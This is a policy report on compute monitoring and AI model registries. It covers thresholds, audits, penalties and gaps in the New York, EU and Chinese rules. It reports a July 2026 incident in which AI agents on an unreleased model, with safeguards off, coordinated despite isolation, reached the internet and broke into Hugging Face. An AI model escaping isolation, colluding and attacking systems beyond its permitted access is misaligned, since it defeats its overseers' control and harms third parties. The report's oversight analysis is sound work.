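Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting unreported training the weakest part of compute monitoring. Inspectors can keep monitoring chips whose locations they know, even if a dangerous model requires little compute. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, and there are many more ordinary buildings of similar size.

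### Replies from supporters of monitoring

Supporters of compute monitoring accept most of these limits but argue that it can still catch the training runs that matter most. The compute used for the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. A developer that wants to build the most capable model therefore needs more hardware each year, even if others can copy last year's model with less. This is a good argument for monitoring the frontier, but it is weaker for abilities that are already dangerous, because they will become cheaper to reproduce.

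Supporters also argue that hiding a training run takes extra compute and power. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against their power meter required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If the same were true of a large run, a developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need 87 to 165 MW instead of 45 MW. The site would then be easier to spot in satellite images, even if the disguise hid the pattern of training from the meter.

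*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes that inspectors first exclude hardware that can't support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then check the rest. Few companies own tens of thousands of AI chips, so almost everyone would be exempt from inspection. The exclusion would become riskier if developers learned to train large models across many small machines.

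*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends combining evidence from cloud customer checks, chip tracking, tamper-resistant logs and physical audits, possibly with satellite images and energy data. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s and later uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors work under treaties that give them access to sites, and no such treaty exists for AI.

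The benefit of combining evidence also depends on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose a hidden site has a 50% chance of being found by satellite, 40% from chip records and 30% through an employee's report. If these chances are independent, all three methods will miss the site 21% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). But a small site has less cooling equipment, fewer chips and fewer employees, so a site that escapes one method is more likely to escape the others.

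## Proposals for closing the gaps

The table below applies the rules of China, the EU and New York to six cases. "Covered" means the case creates a duty to file, notify or register. The chatbot's model took 10^24 FLOP to train and the frontier models took 2 × 10^26. Every company in the table has more than $500 million in revenue, works partly in New York and sells AI services in Europe.

| Case | China | European Union | New York |
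|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on a mid-sized model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Frontier model released as open weights by a developer that runs no public service in China | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lightly fine-tuned copy of another company's model, offered to the public | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
| New version of a registered model, from the same pre-training run | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
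| Frontier model used only by its developer | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Model that an army trains for itself | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

No case falls under all three sets of rules, and the military model falls under none. In the New York column, "covered" means only that the company must register, because the state's list will not name the model. Companies still have lesser duties in some of the uncovered cases. For example, New York requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

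The answer would change if a defence contractor trained the military model. The contractor would have to register in New York, because the exceptions in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text of the RAISE Act, don't cover companies that work for the armed forces.

### A ban on using unregistered models

A legislature could strengthen any register by making it illegal to use unregistered models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed this in a 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*.

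Under one proposal, the government would set a threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Developers of models above it would report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data. No company, public body or private person could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

The ban would also make the penalties work. If a developer gave deceptive or inadequate information, the office would at least remove its model from the register, and customers would have to stop using it. A developer that lied about one model would therefore risk losing all its income from that model. Customers would also have a reason to ask for proof of registration before signing a contract.

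Hadfield and colleagues argue that even a simple duty to register would separate scrupulous developers from those that deserve a closer look. That works if someone outside the company knows about the unregistered model. A developer that keeps a model secret draws no attention by failing to register it, because officials don't know the model exists.

The commentary leaves it unclear whether a developer's own staff would count as users. The ban is aimed at developers as well as their customers, so on a broad reading internal use would be illegal until the company registered. But internal use would involve no customer who could ask for proof of registration.

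Hadfield and colleagues suggested putting the office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and thought existing laws, such as export control laws, might be enough to start. Executive Order 14110 was revoked by the next president, which is a reason to prefer new legislation.

### What a fuller register would collect

Hadfield also co-wrote *AI Model Registries*, the 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The two proposals are therefore better read as successive versions of one idea than as independent support for it.

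The later version replaces the comparison with GPT-4 with numbers. As an example, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had been shown to make such work easier.

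Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given piece of text. Some designs use only a small part of the model at a time. The extra conditions cover models that a compute threshold would miss. By the approximation used earlier for the EU threshold, training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below 10^26, but the model would still qualify because of its size.

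| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, contacts, a unique name for each version, its status and its deployment date |
| Size and compute | Total and active parameters, and all training compute including fine-tuning |
| Training data | Number of tokens and broad types, such as text, images or genetic data |
| Design | General type, kinds of layer and important innovations |
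| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters and the name of any cloud provider |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, data or code |
| Security and testing | Protection of the weights, results of the developer's own tests and monitoring after release |
| Purpose | A few sentences on what the model does, and its other major uses |

McKernon and colleagues left out the origin and copyright status of the training data and the location of the hardware, because developers would resist and a leak could help thieves or saboteurs. They also didn't require any particular safety test, because they considered existing tests too immature.

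Reported compute would have to be within 10% of an independent assessment. An official would need the developer's training logs as well as the cloud bill to check this, because the bill doesn't show utilisation.

Developers would review each entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought that the quarterly reports the Commerce Department had proposed were too burdensome and that yearly ones would go out of date.

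The rule that a new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds earlier ones by, say, 20% could leave a loophole. If officials compared each version only with the one before, a developer could make a model 19% larger in each of five successive updates without having to file a full entry, although the last version would be about 2.4 times the original size (1.19^5). Officials could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that the developer had described in full.

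### Lessons from registers in other industries

McKernon and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with other industries, but some of these comparisons suggest that registration should happen earlier than they propose. In the United States, a company must register a new drug before clinical trials begin and a pesticide before manufacturing starts. Regulators review nuclear plants from the design stage. Under the proposal, an AI developer would not have to register a model until it was about to give the public access.

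McKernon and colleagues chose this later date because information from early in development is less reliable and many models are never released. They acknowledged that a model could do harm before release and wanted governments to eventually learn about models earlier, but judged that this would require far more staff and cooperation.

An attack in July 2026 suggests that closing this gap only in the long term would be too late. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off some of the model's safeguards to test its hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Under the 2024 design,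 OpenAI would not have had to register the unreleased model.

The American rules for dangerous pathogens are a better precedent for private models. An organisation that holds a listed pathogen must register even if it never sells anything. It must say who has access and how it secures the material. Inspectors confirm the information, and officials check the backgrounds of key people.

EU chemical law has a useful approach to secrecy. Companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it. The public can see how the substance is classified and labelled, but not its full composition or manufacturing process, which stay confidential.

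These comparisons are limited because a registered chemical stays the same, whereas a developer can change a model with a small amount of fine-tuning and copy it at almost no cost. A model's entry therefore needs to be updated much more often to stay accurate.

### Which remedy closes which gap

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Who would have to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration at the start of training or internal use | Private models | Legislatures | The EU requires early notice of models meant for its market; New York registers only the developer |
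| Version-level entries with permanent identifiers | Updates and fine-tuned copies | Agencies that run registers | Not adopted |
| Reports from compute providers | Developers that never register | Legislatures and cloud companies | Proposed in the United States in 2024 but apparently not in force |
| Matching against independent lists | Unknown compliance | Agencies and outside researchers | Possible for China's public filings; New York must publish a list of developers |
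| Audits with penalties | False or missing entries | Legislatures, agencies and auditors | All three regimes have penalties; Illinois requires independent audits from 2027 |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Private models and changes between reports | Developers or legislatures | None of the three regimes requires them |
| Confidential exchange between governments | Information that only one government has | Agencies | New York's office may share reports; no international register exists |

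Earlier registration would help most with private models, but lawmakers would have to choose when the duty begins. If it began with training, officials would hear about many runs that the developer later abandoned. Entries would be more accurate if the duty began with internal use, but a developer could then delay registration by calling months of real work "testing".

A register could require developers to file in two stages. When a large training run began, the developer would send a short notice with a provisional name, the expected compute and any cloud provider. It would complete the entry before staff used the model for work such as writing the company's code. If the developer abandoned the run, it would have to file only the short notice.

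New York could require the full entry when a large developer decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". The state's law already requires the developer to explain in its safety framework how it reviews its risk assessments when it makes that decision, so a company that follows its framework should have a record of when it did so. The Act doesn't define "extensively", so the state would need a clearer rule, such as the first use of the model for anything other than training or evaluating it.

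New York's DIGIT office could try to add such a duty under its existing powers. The EU would have to decide whether its rules cover models that developers do not release, and China would have to amend the article that excludes services not offered to the public.

### Permanent identifiers and outside lists

Names are poor identifiers because developers can reuse a name or give one model several. In the United States, each medical device carries a unique identifier that links it to a public database. A model register could likewise assign a number to each version of a model and record the number of the model it was derived from. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model would then cite the original's number.

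A developer could also confidentially give the register a hash of each version's weights. An inspector could later calculate the hash of a file on the company's servers and check whether it matched the registered one. The rule would have to apply only to versions that somebody puts to use, because weights change constantly during training and one training run could otherwise produce thousands of entries.

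Identifiers would make it easier for outsiders to measure compliance, even if the register stayed mostly secret. McKernon and colleagues proposed a public search page that would show only whether a particular model was registered. A researcher could compile a representative list of 100 models that the law covers and look up each one. If 80 were registered, the estimated compliance rate would be 80%, and the researcher would not need to see the whole register or know its size.

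A carelessly designed public search could reveal unreleased models, because anyone could type in likely names and see which were registered. Officials could prevent this by limiting the search to released versions. The researcher's 80% figure would then apply only to released models.

### Checks by providers, auditors and evaluators

All of these improvements depend on developers telling the truth. Cloud companies could report customers that rent enough chips for a very large training run, and officials could check whether those customers had registered. The law would also need to cover developers that own large clusters, as the 2024 federal proposal did.

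To find models missing from a developer's entries, an auditor could then pick some of the largest computing jobs at random from the cluster's records and ask for the registration number of the model each one produced.

The size of the sample matters a great deal. If two of 40 large jobs produced unregistered models and the auditor checked 10, the chance of missing both would be:

(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56

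The auditor would therefore find at least one of them only about 44% of the time. Checking 20 jobs would raise this to about 76%. These figures assume that the records include every job, which the auditor could partly check by comparing the records with the site's electricity use.

Developers must also face a financial penalty when the state discovers that they failed to file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets this penalty at $1,000 a day. If the state had a 10% chance of discovering the failure after a year, the expected penalty would be $36,500.

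McKernon and colleagues preferred fines based on revenue and cited EU data protection law, under which fines can reach 4% of revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $20 million, or an expected $2 million with the same 10% chance of discovery. The Attorney General's larger penalties narrow the difference but don't remove it.

An embedded evaluator would be an outsider who works inside the company, with ongoing access to its models and staff. The evaluator could notice a new model soon after employees began using it, whereas an auditor might arrive months later. The evaluator could also see when the company gave an old model new tools or removed its safeguards.

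As of December 2026, none of the three regimes required a developer to host an outside assessor on site. New York's large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't give those third parties a right to work on site or to see every model. The state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. According to The Paypers, it will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This gives the state its own experts, but they would still need to know which models to ask for.

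An evaluator who depends on the company for pay and access may hesitate to report it. McKernon and colleagues cite two warnings from other industries: regulators relied on private credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and American aviation officials let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. A law could reduce the risk by having the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. New York already has such a levy, through which large developers share DIGIT's costs. The law would also have to require evaluators to report unregistered models, or a confidentiality agreement could stop them.

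### Exchange between governments

New York's DIGIT office may pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to "other governmental entities", and the shared reports stay exempt from public disclosure. Narayan suggests that states use a secure platform that financial regulators already have, which would not require new legislation. This suits New York because DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

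California and New York could compare the summaries they receive from the same company. If one described an internal model that the other left out, officials could ask why. But New York does not require summaries to name models, so officials might be unable to tell whether two summaries described the same model. To compare them reliably, both states would need to use the same identifier for each model.

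The New York Act does not define "governmental entities", so it is unclear whether officials could share reports with the European Commission. Governments exchange secrets about nuclear material through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps a database mostly restricted to authorised staff and member states. An AI equivalent would need an agreement on who could see the entries. The United States and China would probably be reluctant to show each other their most advanced private models.

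### Objections and replies

A central register would be an obvious target for spies, because a single breach could reveal which companies have the strongest models and how they protect them. Governments have a mixed record of protecting sensitive information. McKernon and colleagues cite a 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management that affected 22.1 million records.

The usual reply is to collect less information. Neither registry proposal would have developers hand over weights or datasets, which addresses the worst fear, that a thief could get a working model from the registry. But even a short list of unreleased models would be valuable to a competitor. The additions described above would increase the risk because officials would learn about models earlier and in more detail. Officials could keep test results and security plans in a separate system that fewer people can access.

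Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A new design or an unusual source of training data can be worth a lot of money, and rivals could copy it if it leaked. A general description would usually be enough for a register. Officials need to know that a model can process genetic data, for instance, but not how it was trained. However, the public cannot check confidential entries and has to trust that somebody in government reads them.

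High thresholds exempt most small developers from registration for now, though they may complain that large companies can afford lawyers and they can't. The ban on using unregistered models could be a bigger burden, because it affects customers of every size. A small firm that buys a service can ask the seller to guarantee that the model is registered or below the threshold, but if it downloads open weights from an anonymous developer, it has nobody to ask for that guarantee.

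People also disagree about how strict the rules for open models should be. Supporters of open models say that outsiders can examine them more easily and that sharing them stops a few companies from holding too much power. McKernon and colleagues expect that these models may need stricter rules, because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies. A register would serve both sides by recording which models are open, but people who already had a copy of an open model could still use it after it was removed from the register.

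Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training runs grow and methods improve. The 2023 proposal would have become outdated especially quickly because its threshold was based on a single model, which newer ones soon surpassed.

McKernon and colleagues recommend revising the compute thresholds regularly and replacing them with tests of ability when those become reliable. Their lower threshold for high-risk fields already helps with specialised models. In my view, a register needs both thresholds and tests, because a threshold can apply before training begins, when there is nothing to test, but only a test can show that a small model is dangerous.

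State secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A government won't publish a list of the models it uses for intelligence or weapons, because the list would help its enemies. But it could keep a classified register with the same fields as the public one and let a few legislators inspect it. This would help the government keep track of its own models, since one agency in a large bureaucracy may not know what another is doing.

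The public still could not check the list or calculate total coverage. Suppose a public register contained all 400 civilian models in a country. If the armed forces had 20 more, the register would cover about 95% of all models, and if they had 100 more, it would cover 80%. An outsider would see the same 400 entries in both cases. Publishing the number of classified models would not solve this, because nobody outside the government could verify it. In a country with a secret military programme, the public therefore cannot confirm that a register lists every model.

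### A private frontier model under a stronger register

An amended version of the 2024 design could require developers to send a notice when training begins and complete the entry before using the model internally, even if they never plan to sell it.

1. In January it begins a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 operations on about 96,000 rented H100 chips. It sends the short notice and receives a number for the model.
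2. The cloud provider reports the rental separately. Officials compare the two reports and find that the declared compute is plausible.
3. Training ends in April. Before engineers use the model to write code, the company completes the entry with the model's size, test results and security measures.
4. By September, further training has added 0.7 × 10^26 operations. This is an increase of about 23%, above the 20% limit, so the company submits a full entry for the new version.
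5. An auditor checks a sample of the company's large computing jobs against its registration numbers.

Officials would know about the model from its first day of training, but the public would not find it on the search page, which shows only released versions. Under New York's actual rules, the company would be on a list by name, and the state might learn something about the model from a quarterly summary.

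The design would be much less effective if the company hid the model. If the company used its own data centre, there would be no cloud provider to report it. Officials might know about the building, but the company could say that the chips were serving its chatbot. The ban on using unregistered models would have little effect because the model has no customers. An employee, an embedded evaluator or an inspector with access to the computing records would have to discover the model.

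The company could also move the model's abilities out of the register without breaking the rules. It might use the large model to write training material for a smaller one with 2 × 10^11 active parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Training the smaller model would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below all of the general thresholds. The smaller model would have to be registered only if it met the condition for high-risk fields, and the company might not have tested for that.

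Even a complete and accurate entry would not make a model safe. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left licensing out of their design, so officials could not refuse an entry or order a company to stop using its model. If a model escaped from a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, officials could use the register to find out which model was involved and whom to call, but they would need a separate law to make the company that registered it switch it off.
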